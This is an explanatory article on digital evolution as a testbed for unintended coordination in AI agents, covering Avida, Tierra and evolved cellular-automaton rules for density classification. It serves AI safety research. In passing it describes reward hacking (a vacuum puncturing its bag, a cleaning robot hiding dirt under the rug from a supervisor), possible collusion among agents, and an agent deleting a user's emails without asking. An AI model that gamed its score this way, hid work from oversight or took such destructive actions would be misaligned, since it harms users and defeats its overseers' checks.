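# Digital evolution as a testbed for unintended coordination in AI agents

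## What a digital-evolution testbed is and why it is proposed for AI safety

Digital evolution is evolution run in a computer. The computer repeatedly copies a population of digital genomes with random changes, and some genomes leave more copies than others. A genome can be any data the computer copies and mutates, such as a table of rules, a short program, or the weights of a neural network. Engineers use the method to design things such as gaits for walking robots, and biologists use it for experiments that would be slow or impossible in living organisms. Some AI researchers now propose breeding artificial agents to see which behaviours arise that nobody designed, including coordination between agents, before developers release AI agents that might do something similar.

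A digital-evolution testbed is a world built so that behaviour can arise in it, an observer can record that behaviour, and an experimenter can rerun the world with one condition changed. Its value to AI safety depends on what evolved systems reveal about unintended coordination, and on whether those findings hold for learned agents acting in an open environment. Learned agents get their behaviour mainly from gradient training, which makes many small adjustments to a network's weights, each in the direction that improves a score. An open environment, such as the live internet, is one where nobody has listed the people, software and other agents that an agent will meet.

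### Copying, variation and differential success

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that evolution occurs wherever things replicate, the copies vary, and the variants differ in how well they compete. None of these conditions requires DNA, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers in the field, explains how software meets each one. Replication means copying a data structure in memory. Variation comes from random changes to elements of that structure, and many systems also build a child from parts of two parents. Variants compete either on a score that the experimenter computes or for something scarce, such as memory.

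Avida is a widely used platform for digital-evolution research. *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) describes each Avida genome as a list of computer instructions, with 26 possible instructions at every position. By running its instructions in sequence, the program sets aside memory for a daughter program, copies itself there, and splits the daughter off. Copying errors sometimes give the daughter a different instruction. If the change speeds up copying, its descendants take a growing share of the memory and processor time.

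Other testbeds use simpler genomes. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update by the same rule, based only on a cell's own state and the states of its neighbours. Suppose each cell is either on or off, and its next state depends on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbours are on. The rule is a table with 18 entries (two present states times nine possible counts), so there are $2^{18}$, or 262,144, possible rules. One of them is Conway's Game of Life, in which an "off" cell turns on if exactly three neighbours are on, and an "on" cell stays on if two or three are. To evolve such rules, an experimenter can treat the 18 entries as the genome and flip one at random as the mutation.

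*Programmable Cellular Automata* (2026) writes the rule as a Python function instead of a table. People find such functions easier to read than the neural networks that some recent automata use. The result is still a cellular automaton as long as the function takes in only the states of the surrounding cells and returns the next state. Genetic programming, a form of evolution whose genomes are computer programs, can then evolve the function. These programs are often written as trees of operations. One tree might encode the rule "if more than four neighbours are on, turn on; otherwise turn off". A mutation could change the four to a five, and recombination could cut a branch from this tree and insert it into another.

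These ideas are about as old as the digital computer. Taylor, Dorin and Korb (2015), in *Digital Genesis*, trace them to John von Neumann, who asked in the late 1940s how complicated machines could evolve from simpler ones. He designed a self-reproducing machine on a two-dimensional cellular automaton that could survive some mutations and pass them on, but he died in 1957 without having run it. Nils Aall Barricelli, working in von Neumann's group at Princeton from 1953 to 1956, ran experiments on a one-dimensional automaton and saw groups of states that reproduced themselves, exchanged material and lived as parasites on other groups. Later, when two groups tried to reproduce into the same space, he had their genomes play a simple game to decide which got it. Most of the work of the next thirty years treated evolution as a tool for optimisation, until a workshop in 1987 revived the study of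 artificial life. Taylor and colleagues also caution that many of these worlds produce an early burst of novelty and then settle into a state where nothing qualitatively new appears. Running such a world for longer is therefore a poor way to search it for rare behaviour.

### Selection by a score and selection by survival

A fitness function is an automatic score that an experimenter uses to decide which genomes to copy. Lehman and colleagues suggest scoring a legged robot by how far it walks before it falls. The controllers that travel farthest become the parents of the next generation. Selection by survival uses no such score. Programs compete for space or processor time, and those that copy themselves persist.

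A survival world can be very small. *Which Structures Carry Information?* (2024) uses self-copying programs on a 6 × 6 grid for 100 updates. The programs earn nothing for performing tasks, so only the speed of replication matters. One run still involves about 390 million pairs of a variable and a time step, and the simulator records the cause of every change, giving researchers data that no field biologist has.

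The two kinds of selection produce different kinds of surprise. When programs are selected by score, the surprise comes from a gap between what the score measures and what the experimenter wanted. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt, so it punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt forever. Anyone who watches the top scorers can catch this. When programs are selected by survival, the surprise is a new way of getting copied, often at another program's expense. Parasites, for example, appeared in Tierra, a world of self-copying programs that Tom Ray built in 1990. Because there is no score to inspect, the investigator has to work out which programs depend on which.

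The two are less distinct than they sound. Avida's standard set-up rewards certain traits in addition to self-copying. And an experimenter who selects for a score always also unintentionally selects for whatever survives copying intact. Early experimenters in genetic programming found that their programs grew larger and filled with code that did nothing. This extra code made random changes less likely to hit the code that mattered, so longer programs had more undamaged offspring, even though the extra code did not raise their scores.

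### Emergence, coordination and unintended behaviour

Surprise is a poor thing to measure because it depends on what the observer expected. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge this, and they warn that people overestimate in hindsight how predictable an outcome was. A testbed needs terms that apply in the same way to a cell, a program and an agent built on a large language model.

Emergence is the easiest concept to apply to AI agents. A phenomenon is emergent if it results from lower-level parts but is best understood at a more abstract level. In the Game of Life, a pattern of five "on" cells called a glider travels diagonally across the grid, although the rule contains nothing about movement. Parasitism in Tierra is likewise a relation between programs that is not defined in the instruction set. A division of labour among language-model agents sharing a workspace would also be emergent if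 no prompt had assigned it.

Coordination is behaviour in which what one agent or cell does depends on others in a way that changes the joint outcome. Every cell in a cellular automaton depends on its neighbours by construction, so the cells coordinate only if the whole grid reaches a state it would not have reached had they ignored each other. Two programs coordinate if one runs the other's code and the population changes as a result. A language-model agent coordinates if it drops a step from its plan because of a note another agent left in a shared file, and the project turns out differently. The parties don't have to agree or both benefit, so a parasite and its host can meet this definition.

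That definition is very wide, and the word "unintended" narrows it. Unintended behaviour is behaviour that the designer neither specified nor wanted, whether or not it scores well. Unspecified behaviour is often welcome, and is a large part of why people use evolution. Ray hoped for a strange and varied ecology, so his parasites were unspecified but hardly unwanted. If one company's software agent were a parasite on another's, at least one of the companies would not want it. Whether a run has produced unintended coordination therefore depends on what its designer wanted, and the designer should write that down before the run, so that the judgement is not made in hindsight.

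### The case for using evolved systems in safety research

Although the experimenter writes every rule in such worlds, running them is still useful because the outcome of many programs can't be known without running them, a well-known result in theoretical computer science. That result justifies experiments in general. The argument that evolved systems in particular can help AI safety comes largely from three papers.

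*Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) takes five kinds of machine-learning accident that Amodei and colleagues (2016) described and shows how each can arise in an office-cleaning robot with an evolved controller. The robot may knock over a vase on its way to the dirt (a negative side effect), or make new messes and score for cleaning them (reward hacking). If thorough inspection is impractical and a supervisor only glances at the room, the robot may score well by leaving dirt under the rug. It may also do damage while it is still learning, or meet situations that its training did not include. None of the five is specifically about coordination. Lehman comes closest to that topic when he suggests that the evolution of cooperation in animals could teach researchers how agents come to take account of each other's goals.

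He also proposes evolving the tests instead of the agent. Evolution tends to yield many different solutions, which suits a search for rare failures; Nguyen and colleagues had already used it in 2015 to find images that a vision network misread with high confidence. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a more recent design, in which genomes encode maps with corridors and ruts, layers of cost and risk, and scripts of disturbances. The experimenter runs an unmodified navigation system through each map with many random seeds and scores the map by the faults it causes, such as plans that flip back and forth or a robot that stands still when a safe move exists. Because the system under test does not evolve, the experimenter does not have to argue that an evolved agent resembles it. But the search selects for the faults its scores measure, which in this design are the faults of a single robot.

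Lehman acknowledges that most existing worlds are of limited use for studying safety. They are closed, meaning that the builder has fixed every state, action and rule, and they usually contain little more than walls, a light switch or tokens to collect. Researchers cannot test whether a robot avoids harmful side effects if it has nothing to damage, so he suggests adding deep holes and fragile valuables to the standard mazes. He leaves open whether evolved systems have different safety problems from machine-learning systems, given that evolution does not follow a gradient and some forms of it optimise no explicit objective.

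Ecoffet and colleagues concentrate on those last forms, which they call open-ended search, meaning processes meant to keep innovating without a fixed goal. They distinguish three things that can differ. The ideal objective is what the experimenter has in mind, the explicit incentives are what drives the search, and the agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary training, the explicit incentive is close to a direct translation of the ideal objective. In open-ended search it is more of a guess, for instance that a world which rewards only survival and reproduction will eventually produce intelligence. Human hunger is an example of how agent incentives can Differ from explicit ones. It encouraged our ancestors to eat enough to survive, but in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does.

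The freedom that makes open-ended search creative also makes it hard to control. Attempts to control biological systems have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, while the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage and had no effect on the problem they were meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues want to study control in low-stakes but representative systems before anything important depends on it. One of their experiments is to run a world for a fixed time, fork it into copies with different random seeds, and measure how far the copies diverge. The same experiment could show how consistently collusion develops from a given starting point. If every fork develops the same collusive habit, the conditions at the fork are producing it, and an engineer can try changing them. If only one fork in fifty does, a single run without collusion is weak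 evidence of safety.

The proposal depends on evolved systems being representative of learned agents. Ecoffet and colleagues say that open-ended evolution and open-ended machine learning share an abstract core, although their mechanisms differ. They do not test this claim, and they say that they offer few confident recommendations. They leave open how far findings about evolved systems also hold for learned agents.

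The third paper, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, a position paper by Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), moves the argument to agents built on language models. Its definition of open-endedness is relative to an observer. Suppose an observer watches everything the system produces up to time $s$, then stops learning and predicts what it will produce at a later time $u$. Write $e(s, u)$ for the average error of that prediction. The system is novel if, for every $s < u$, there is some still later time $v$ with

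$$e(s, v) > e(s, u),$$

so that an observer who stopped learning at $s$ always has something harder to predict ahead. It is learnable if $e(u, v) < e(s, v)$ whenever $s < u < v$, which means that watching for longer helps. From this Sheth and colleagues argue that a safety check made once can go out of date: the expected harm of one product may lie below an acceptable threshold and that of a later product above it.

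The warning is reasonable, but the definition does not prove it. Novelty in this sense measures how hard the products are to predict, and an unpredictable product can be harmless. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that the parallel claim about alignment with human values does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. Their practical evidence consists of reported incidents. In one, an agent running on the OpenClaw software began deleting a user's emails after it had compressed its working memory and lost an instruction to ask first. The deletion was unintended, but it involved neither evolution nor a second agent. Sheth and colleagues present such cases as precursors because fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use.

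They argue that open-ended systems are hard to reproduce and that their outcomes are hard to trace to causes. This is a good argument for small digital worlds, where the same seed can reproduce the same run. In response to the view that groups of agents will tend to regulate themselves, they argue that coordination in a controlled setting is not evidence of safety, because it may not last in a less constrained one and because collective behaviour can also amplify failures. Cooperation among programs in a testbed is therefore not enough to show that they are safe.

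Biologists have since made the stronger claim that AI systems may themselves begin to evolve. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from the open environment. This applies the distinction between score and survival to deployed systems. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks they overstate how close the danger is, and their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) appeals to the precautionary principle. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Rana and Singh find the distinction useful but say that regulators cannot act on it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

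The programs in Avida and Tierra also change differently from evolvable AI. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve itself by design, whereas organisms depend on useful mutations. The programs in Avida and Tierra depend on them too, so their rate of change is a poor guide to how fast evolvable AI might change.

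## Evolving coordination in a cellular automaton, step by step

The density classification task is a standard exercise in evolving coordination. It uses a one-dimensional cellular automaton, a ring of cells that are each 0 or 1. Every cell must change to whichever value most cells had at the start, and then stay that way. No cell can count all the 1s, as an ordinary program would, because each has access to only a few neighbours on either side and the ring has no central memory to hold a total.

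Experimenters who set this task want the cells to coordinate, so success is intended. But they don't specify how the cells should do it, and evolution usually finds a method that scores well without doing what they had in mind. The task is small enough for researchers to work out exactly what that method is and why it scores well.

### Why local voting fails

The obvious rule is a local vote, in which each cell takes whichever state is more common in its neighbourhood. With radius 1, the neighbourhood is the cell itself and one neighbour on each side. Consider the ring

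$$110011000,$$

in which the last cell is next to the first. It has four 1s and five 0s, so it should end as all 0s. But every 1 has another 1 beside it, and every 0 has another 0 beside it. Every cell already agrees with its local majority, so the ring never changes.

A wider vote has the same problem. Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das (1996), in *Evolving Cellular Automata with Genetic Algorithms*, tested a radius-3 vote, which counts seven cells, on 10,000 random rings of 149 cells, and it scored zero. The vote quickly turns stretches of mostly 1s into solid 1s and stretches of mostly 0s into solid 0s. The pattern then stops changing, because the cells at a border between two stretches receive no information about which stretch is longer. That information would have to cross whole stretches, which can be many times longer than a neighbourhood.

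### The genetic algorithm and its test cases

The standard set-up has 149 cells, an odd number so that there are no ties, and radius 3, so each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of three neighbours on each side. These seven cells can form $2^7 = 128$ patterns, and a rule is a table of 128 bits that gives the next state for each pattern. There are $2^{128}$ possible tables, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Researchers turned to evolution because there are too many tables to try them all and because, as *Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* (2007) notes, working backwards from the desired global behaviour to a local rule is extremely difficult.

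Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das evolved these tables with a genetic algorithm, which works as follows.

1. The computer makes 100 random tables. Some are nearly all 0s, some nearly all 1s, and the rest are spread evenly in between.
2. It makes 100 starting rings, half with a majority of 1s and half with a majority of 0s. The share of 1s is also spread evenly, from none to all.
3. It runs every table on every ring for up to about 298 steps, twice the number of cells. A table's fitness is the fraction of rings that it brings to the correct uniform state. A ring with 148 correct cells earns nothing.
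4. It copies the 20 best tables unchanged into the next generation.
5. It makes 80 new tables by crossover. It picks two of the best 20, cuts both at the same random position, and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. It then flips two random bits in each new table.
6. It returns to step 2 with fresh rings, and stops after 100 generations.

Mitchell and colleagues deliberately chose the even spread of rings in step 2. If a coin toss sets each cell, almost every ring has close to half 1s, and those rings are the hardest to classify. When the researchers bred tables on such rings, the algorithm rarely found anything better than the random tables it began with. An even spread includes many easy rings, on which early tables can improve. The researchers kept coin-toss rings for a test after the run, and the algorithm never used that test for selection.

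The choice of radius mattered too. Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das found in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata* that none of the 256 possible rules of radius 1 does noticeably better on the exam than chance, which is 50%. In 300 runs with radius 2, the best rule scored 58% on 149 cells and did no better than chance on longer rings. Cells with radius 3 can coordinate over long distances, but an experimenter who had stopped at radius 2 might have concluded that such simple cells can't.

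Details of the algorithm can also make results misleading. Norman Packard, who had evolved rules for this task in 1988, reported that the evolved tables clustered around critical proportions of 1s, at what he called the edge of chaos. The Santa Fe group reran the experiment with more standard algorithms and found the best tables elsewhere, with about half of their entries set to 1. According to Crutchfield and colleagues, Packard's clustering was an artefact of his algorithm. Anyone who uses a testbed to claim that evolution favours some behaviour should therefore try a second algorithm first.

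### Rules written as trees

Genetic programming can store such a rule as a tree of Boolean operations instead of a table, with the seven cells of the neighbourhood as its leaves. The tree can be compact, as it is for a famous rule that Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin designed by hand in 1978 for research on reliable computation, not for this task. *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* writes this rule as two majority votes. A cell in state 0 takes the majority state among itself and the cells one and three places to its left, while a cell in state 1 uses the cells at the same distances to its right.

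Since the cell already has one of the three votes, the rule simplifies. Write $x$ for the cell's present state, $l_1$ and $l_3$ for the cells one and three places to the left, and $r_1$ and $r_3$ for those to the right. The next state is

$$x' = (\lnot x \land l_1 \land l_3) \lor (x \land (r_1 \lor r_3)).$$

A 0 turns into a 1 only if both left-hand cells are 1, and a 1 stays 1 if either right-hand cell is 1.

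The two kinds of genome respond very differently to mutation. Flipping a bit in a table changes the outcome for one pattern. If a mutation in the tree replaces the "and" between $l_1$ and $l_3$ with an "or", it changes the outcome for every pattern in which the cell is 0 and those two cells differ, which is 32 of the 128. Tree mutations are therefore larger and more orderly. (A third option is a small neural network trained by gradients, but that needs outputs that vary smoothly.)

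Andre, Bennett and Koza (1996), in *Discovery by Genetic Programming of a Cellular Automata Rule*, bred such trees and found a rule that correctly classifies about 82.3% of 149-cell rings whose cells are set by coin toss, compared with just under 82% for the Gács-Kurdyumov-Levin rule. The evolved rule uses many kinds of region and a complex set of long-distance signals.

It is hard to say how much of this success came from the trees, because the search was also very large. Andre and colleagues used a population of 51,200, and Crutchfield and colleagues estimate that the search took about 2,500 times as much computing as their own. Results from a later method that also evolves expression trees suggest that the large budget wasn't the only reason for the success. *Gene Expression Programming* reports two rules at 82.513% and 82.55%, from runs with 30 genomes, 25 test rings and 50 generations.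 Their margin over the genetic-programming rule is about 0.2 percentage points, and the sampling error on 100,000 test rings is about 0.1, so the three rules are better treated as equally accurate, although the paper presents its two as better.

The largest further improvement came from changing the test cases. Juillé and Pollack used a form of coevolution that adjusted the test rings as the rules improved, favouring densities that best separated good rules from bad ones. Their best rule reached 86.3%. In *Discovery of the Boolean Functions to the Best Density-Classification Rules*, Ferreira treated two coevolved rules as the best known and looked for the formulas behind their tables.

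### Block expansion and particles

The 300 runs of the original genetic algorithm produced three kinds of rule. In 11 runs, the best rule gave the same answer for almost every ring, so it was right half the time. In 280 runs, the best rule was block-expanding. Only nine runs produced rules that carry information around the ring.

A block-expanding rule has a default answer. One such rule turns the ring to all 0s unless the ring contains a run of at least seven adjacent (or nearly adjacent) 1s, which then grows until it fills the ring. This rule gets about 90% of the evenly spread test rings right, since dense rings usually contain a long run of 1s and sparse rings usually don't, but only about 65% of coin-toss rings.

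This process never compares one region of the ring with another. The cells coordinate in the broad sense, because a block can spread only if cells respond to their neighbours. But the decision depends on whether one short pattern occurs anywhere, and Mitchell and colleagues did not count that as the global coordination they were looking for. Block expansion is therefore the unintended behaviour in this experiment, judged by what the designers specified and wanted.

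The information-carrying rules begin like the local vote, by turning stretches of mostly 1s into solid 1s and stretches of mostly 0s into solid 0s. They differ from the local vote at the borders between these stretches. In the best of them, a border with 1s on its left and 0s on its right stays in place. A border with 0s on its left and 1s on its right opens into a checkerboard of alternating 0s and 1s, which grows by one cell per step in each direction.

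Suppose that the ring has settled into one stretch of 60 zeros and one of 89 ones, with a checkerboard region between them that expands into both at the same speed. The zeros are the shorter stretch, so they disappear first, after 60 steps. The checkerboard's edge then collides with the standing border, which creates a new edge between the ones and the checkerboard. This new edge moves at three cells per step and catches the far edge of the checkerboard after another 60 steps, leaving the ring all 1s. The rule has compared the two lengths by which took less time to cross, without any cell counting.

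Crutchfield and colleagues call these moving edges "particles". A random ring usually holds many stretches, so several races go on at once. Local races finish first, and their results feed into larger ones. For example, two races take place inside a stretch of nine zeros followed by twelve ones, with standing borders at both ends. Ignoring the width of the edges, after 14 steps the stretch consists of fifteen ones followed by six zeros, so the lead of the ones has grown from three cells to nine. The border that remains is a standing border in a new position, and it can take part in races with stretches farther away.

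This account of the evolved rule could be just a plausible reading of a picture, so Crutchfield and colleagues tested it. With Wim Hordijk, they built a model that includes only the particles, their speeds, their collisions and how often each kind appears. The model predicted an accuracy of 77.5% for the best rule of that run, which matched the automaton's score. It predicted 74.7% for one of that rule's ancestors, which scored only 69.1%, because the model left out a temporary kind of region. The particles therefore explain most of the performance.

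### What longer rings expose

A rule table does not depend on the size of the ring, so a tester can run the same rule on a longer ring without further evolution. Crutchfield and colleagues report these accuracies on rings where a coin toss set each cell's starting state.

| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local majority, radius 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Block expansion | 65.6% | 52.3% | 50.4% |
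| Particles, equal speeds | 77.5% | 74.0% | 72.8% |
| Particles, unequal speeds | 76.6% | 68.7% | 64.1% |
| Genetic programming | 82.8% | 76.5% | 72.3% |
| Coevolution | 86.3% | 82.2% | 80.4% |

Block expansion falls to chance, and simple arithmetic explains why. In a coin-toss ring, the chance that a run of seven or more 1s starts at any given cell is $2^{-8}$, since the cell before it must be 0 and the next seven must be 1. A ring of $N$ cells therefore has $N/256$ such runs on average, and the chance of at least one is roughly

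$$1 - e^{-N/256}.$$

This probability is about 44% for a ring of 149 cells, 90% for 599 and 98% for 999. The longest ring nearly always contains a block to expand, so the rule outputs "1" almost regardless of the majority. The block was a useful clue to the majority only at the ring size the rule evolved on. A race between two edges works at any length if there is time for it to finish.

Longer rings also reveal differences between rules that score alike at 149 cells. Two particle rules from different runs are less than one percentage point apart at 149 cells but almost nine apart at 999. In the weaker rule, the competing edges approach their targets at unequal speeds, which gives one side an advantage. Crutchfield and colleagues show an example in which a ring with more 1s than 0s settles into a block of 85 ones and a block of 64 zeros, and the zeros then take over the ring. The genetic-programming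 rule scores five points higher than the better particle rule at 149 cells but no higher at 999. Even the coevolved rule's score falls faster than that of the hand-made Gács-Kurdyumov-Levin rule, although it starts higher.

Accuracy at a single ring size is therefore weak evidence of how the cells solve the task. Sipper and Ruppin evolved rings in which every cell has its own rule table, and these matched the accuracy of the better particle rule at 149 cells with a radius of only 1. As Crutchfield and colleagues point out, Sipper and Ruppin gave no figures for other sizes and did not analyse how their cells reached this accuracy, so it remains unclear what method had evolved.

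A tester needs a change, such as a longer ring, that should defeat the suspected shortcut but not the intended method. Choosing one requires some idea of what the shortcut is. If the evolved rules had relied on a clue that does not depend on length, testing them on longer rings would not have exposed it.

### How the particles evolved

Mitchell and colleagues attribute the scarcity of particle rules partly to their own test cases. The evenly spread rings that helped early rules became too easy for later ones, so block expansion could score 90% with little pressure to improve. Most runs also settled on rules that treat 0s and 1s differently, although swapping every 0 and 1 in a ring should swap the answer. Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber found that breaking this symmetry raises fitness in the short term but hinders the evolution of better rules later.

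Crutchfield and colleagues traced the ancestors of their best particle rule. Until generation 7, the best rules gave the same answer for every ring. In generation 8, crossover joined the first part of a table that nearly always produced 0s to the second part of one that nearly always produced 1s. The child could recognise a few very sparse rings, which raised fitness from 0.50 to 0.61. By generation 13, its descendants used block expansion and had a fitness of 0.82, but they were still barely above chance on coin-toss rings.

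The checkerboard was already present in generation 8, but it did nothing useful. When Crutchfield and colleagues removed it by changing the table entries that sustain it, the rule's fitness stayed exactly the same. Removing it from a generation-17 rule lowered fitness from 0.92 to 0.86 and accuracy on coin-toss rings from 59.5% to 54%. By then evolution had made a harmless by-product part of the mechanism, a process biologists call exaptation. Monitoring fitness alone would not have revealed the checkerboard while it had no effect.

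Fitness was also a poor guide late in the run, when the rules kept improving after the score used to select them had almost stopped rising. Between generations 18 and 33, fitness went from 0.98 to 0.97, which is within the noise, while accuracy on coin-toss rings rose from 69.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy reached 77.5% by generation 64.

### No rule gets every ring right

Land and Belew proved in 1995 that no two-state rule of finite radius correctly classifies every ring of every size. The standard case of 149 cells and radius 3 needs only a short argument.

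Suppose a perfect rule exists. It must leave a ring of all 0s or all 1s unchanged, and it must never let the majority switch between 0s and 1s from one step to the next. If the majority switched, the rule would have to give one answer for the earlier ring and the opposite answer for the later one, which is impossible because both belong to the same run. Now take a lone 1 surrounded by 0s, and let $k$ be the number of 1s it leaves after one step.

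- **If $k = 0$, lone 1s vanish.** Build a ring with a block of 68 ones and seven lone 1s, keeping at least six 0s between each lone 1 and the next 1 in either direction. The ring has 75 ones and 74 zeros. After one step the lone 1s are gone, and the block can have grown by at most three cells at each end. At most 74 ones remain, so the majority has changed sides.
- **If $k \geq 2$, lone 1s multiply.** Shorten the block to 67, so that the ring has 74 ones and 75 zeros. After one step the seven lone 1s have become at least 14, and the block can have lost at most three cells at each end. There are now at least 75 ones, and the majority has changed sides again.
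- **If $k = 1$, a lone 1 always leaves exactly one 1**, perhaps in a new place. A ring with a single 1 and 148 zeros then keeps a single 1 forever and never becomes all 0s.

Every case contradicts the assumption, so no perfect rule exists.

So if a rule gets a perfect score on a sample of rings, the sample missed the rule's failures. The proof doesn't establish how common failures are, and that depends on which rings the tester draws. One ancestor of the best particle rule failed on 2% of the evenly spread rings and 31% of the coin-toss rings, so an error rate is hard to interpret without a description of the test cases.

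The theorem also depends on the exact form of the task, and Crutchfield and colleagues describe two ways around it. Capcarrère and colleagues allowed a different output. Under their rule, each 1 moves one cell to the right if that cell is 0, which spreads the 1s out as far as possible. The ring 110011000 becomes 101010100 after one step and then only rotates. The leftover pair of 0s shows that 0s are in the majority. Fukś then added a second stage, the radius-1 local vote that failed at the start. Applied to 101010100, the vote removes one 1 per step, leaving all 0s after four steps. The combination classifies every ring correctly, but it needs a central controller outside the ring to count the steps and switch all the cells to the second rule at the right time. The original task rules out such a controller.

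The theorem also doesn't apply to cells with hidden memory, because they have more than two states. Knoester, Goldsby and Adami (2014), in *Leveraging Evolutionary Search to Discover Self-Adaptive and Self-Organizing Cellular Automata*, evolved small machines with up to 16 hidden bits per cell. They used rings of only 35 cells with radius 2, and their best machine classified 86.5% of random rings correctly. That figure isn't directly comparable with results on 149 cells, because the majority in a random ring tends to be a larger share of the cells when the ring is short. Some of the machines still did well on rings nine times as long. When Knoester and colleagues held every input from neighbouring cells at 0, performance fell, which is direct evidence that the cells depended on each other. It did not fall to zero, because an isolated cell can settle on the right answer by luck.

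### Synchronisation

In the synchronisation task, all the cells in the ring must end up flashing together from any starting state, all 1 at one step and all 0 at the next. It is easy to write a rule that makes a uniform stretch of cells flash. The difficulty is that two stretches may flash out of step, and one must then replace the other.

Das, Crutchfield, Mitchell and Hanson used a genetic algorithm to evolve rules for this task in 1995. Mitchell and colleagues describe one of these rules, which again works through particles, the moving boundaries between regions, so particles are not specific to majority counting. A tester has to record more than one cell, because a cell alternates between 0 and 1 both when the whole ring is synchronised and when the cell's stretch is out of step with the rest.

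### Evolution with a simpler goal

Both tasks so far score a rule by whether the whole ring reaches a particular state. Stephen Wolfram's minimal models have a much less demanding goal. In the Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?*, he starts from a single coloured cell on an empty line and scores a rule by how many steps the resulting pattern lasts before it dies out. A pattern that never dies out counts as a failure.

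His main model has three colours, one of them blank, and radius 1, which gives 27 possible neighbourhoods. An all-blank neighbourhood must produce a blank cell, so 26 outcomes are free to evolve. Each can change to either of two other colours, so every rule has 52 possible mutations. Evolution starts from a rule under which every pattern dies at once. Each step makes one random mutation and keeps it if the pattern still dies out and lasts at least as long as before. There is no population or crossover, yet different runs reached lifetimes of 107, 162 and 723 steps.

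The search has to keep mutations that make no difference. No single mutation of the starting rule increases the lifetime, so a search that accepted only improvements would never get past that rule. Neutral mutations accumulate until one more mutation has a large effect, so a plot of the best lifetime shows long plateaus broken by sudden jumps. One evolved rule used only 18 of its 26 outcomes. The other eight could take any value, so $3^8 = 6{,}561$ genomes produce the same pattern. A tester who watches only behaviour would see nothing happen during a plateau, although the genome keeps changing and may be one mutation away from a jump.

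Researchers can test every rule in smaller versions of the model, which is impossible for density classification. Wolfram ran all 524,288 left-right symmetric rules with two colours and radius 2. Of these, 77,624 produce patterns that eventually die, and only 77 of those patterns are distinct. Evolution from the starting rule can reach 75 of them. Every chain of single mutations that leads to the other two passes through a rule that selection would reject. An evolutionary search can therefore miss possible behaviour even if it runs forever, and in larger models nobody can list what it missed.

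Wolfram also uses exhaustive search to explain why evolved patterns look so intricate. Among the roughly two billion rules with two colours and radius 2, the ones that last longest before dying all produce elaborate patterns. He concludes that the complexity comes from the goal rather than from the particular path evolution took. In density classification, by contrast, a simple shortcut was enough to score 90%, and it evolved in most runs.

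### Does it help to score rules as a group?

*Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal model of biological evolution* (Houghton, 2025) uses Wolfram's three-colour model to test whether cooperation changes what evolution can find. The population is 100 rules in 25 groups of four. At each generation, the computer deletes the least fit group and replaces it with offspring of the fittest group. Each entry in an offspring's table comes at random from one of two parents, and the computer then redraws one entry with probability 3/4. A rule whose pattern lasts beyond 3,000 steps counts as never dying and gets a fitness of −1.

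Houghton compared two ways of scoring a group. The ordinary scheme adds up its members' lifetimes, while the cooperative scheme counts only the longest, so a group with one good rule can score well even if its other three are poor. He ran each scheme 100 times for 5,000 generations and recorded the longest lifetime in the population. The median was 48.5 steps under the ordinary scheme, 149 under the cooperative one, and 40 in a third version with no groups or recombination. Long-lived rules are rare, so the gap between the two schemes is wider than it looks. In a random sample of ten million rules, those lasting more than 48.5 steps were about 13 times as common as those lasting more than 149.

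The likely reason is diversity. In a typical run of the ordinary scheme, 97 of the 100 rules ended with the same lifetime, 52 steps, while in a typical cooperative run only 29 shared the most successful lifetime, 167 steps. Weak rules protected by a strong one stayed in the population, so their table entries could still be recombined. Houghton compares this to the Baldwin effect, in which learning keeps alive animals that carry only part of a useful set of genes, so the rest of the set has time to evolve.

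The rules "cooperate" only in the sense that members of a group share a fate, because the experimenter scores them together. Each rule runs alone on its own line of cells and does not affect any other rule's pattern. The experiment is therefore evidence about how group scoring shapes a search, and it contains no coordination between agents. The comparison also somewhat favours the cooperative scheme, because Houghton measured success by the best rule in the population, which is what that scheme selects for. He did not search systematically over parameters or allow breeding between groups, though he reports that groups of three or five gave similar results.

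## Selection by a score: loopholes, simulator bugs and test recognition

Block expansion took over most of the density-classification runs because it was easy to reach and scored 90%. The same thing can happen wherever an automatic score decides which genomes the computer copies. Selection compares only scores, so a genome that scores well by an unwanted method leaves as many copies as one that scores equally well by the intended method. Which one takes over depends on which appears first and how quickly their descendants improve.

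Which behaviour evolves first depends partly on how many genomes produce it, so a search can favour a common behaviour that the experimenter would not have chosen. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved simple two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. They wondered whether evolution would find the classic solution of making small corrections to the left and right, but many of their robots spun towards the light in loops instead. According to Lehman and colleagues, an extremely large share of possible genomes produce spinning, while only a tiny share produce the classic solution, which needs a delicate balance of weights. Spinning was also a good solution because it still worked at high speed and the robots got stuck in corners less often.

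An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose one random genome in 1,000 builds a body that falls over in a useful direction, and one in 1,000,000 builds a body that walks. With 300 new random genomes per generation, a faller should turn up within about four generations and a walker after about 3,300. Real evolution builds on earlier successes instead of drawing at random, which puts the walker at a further disadvantage. The first walker will probably stumble, and it has to compete with fallers that selection has been refining for a long time. Walkers can lose even if a good walker would eventually score far higher.

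### The 2018 collection

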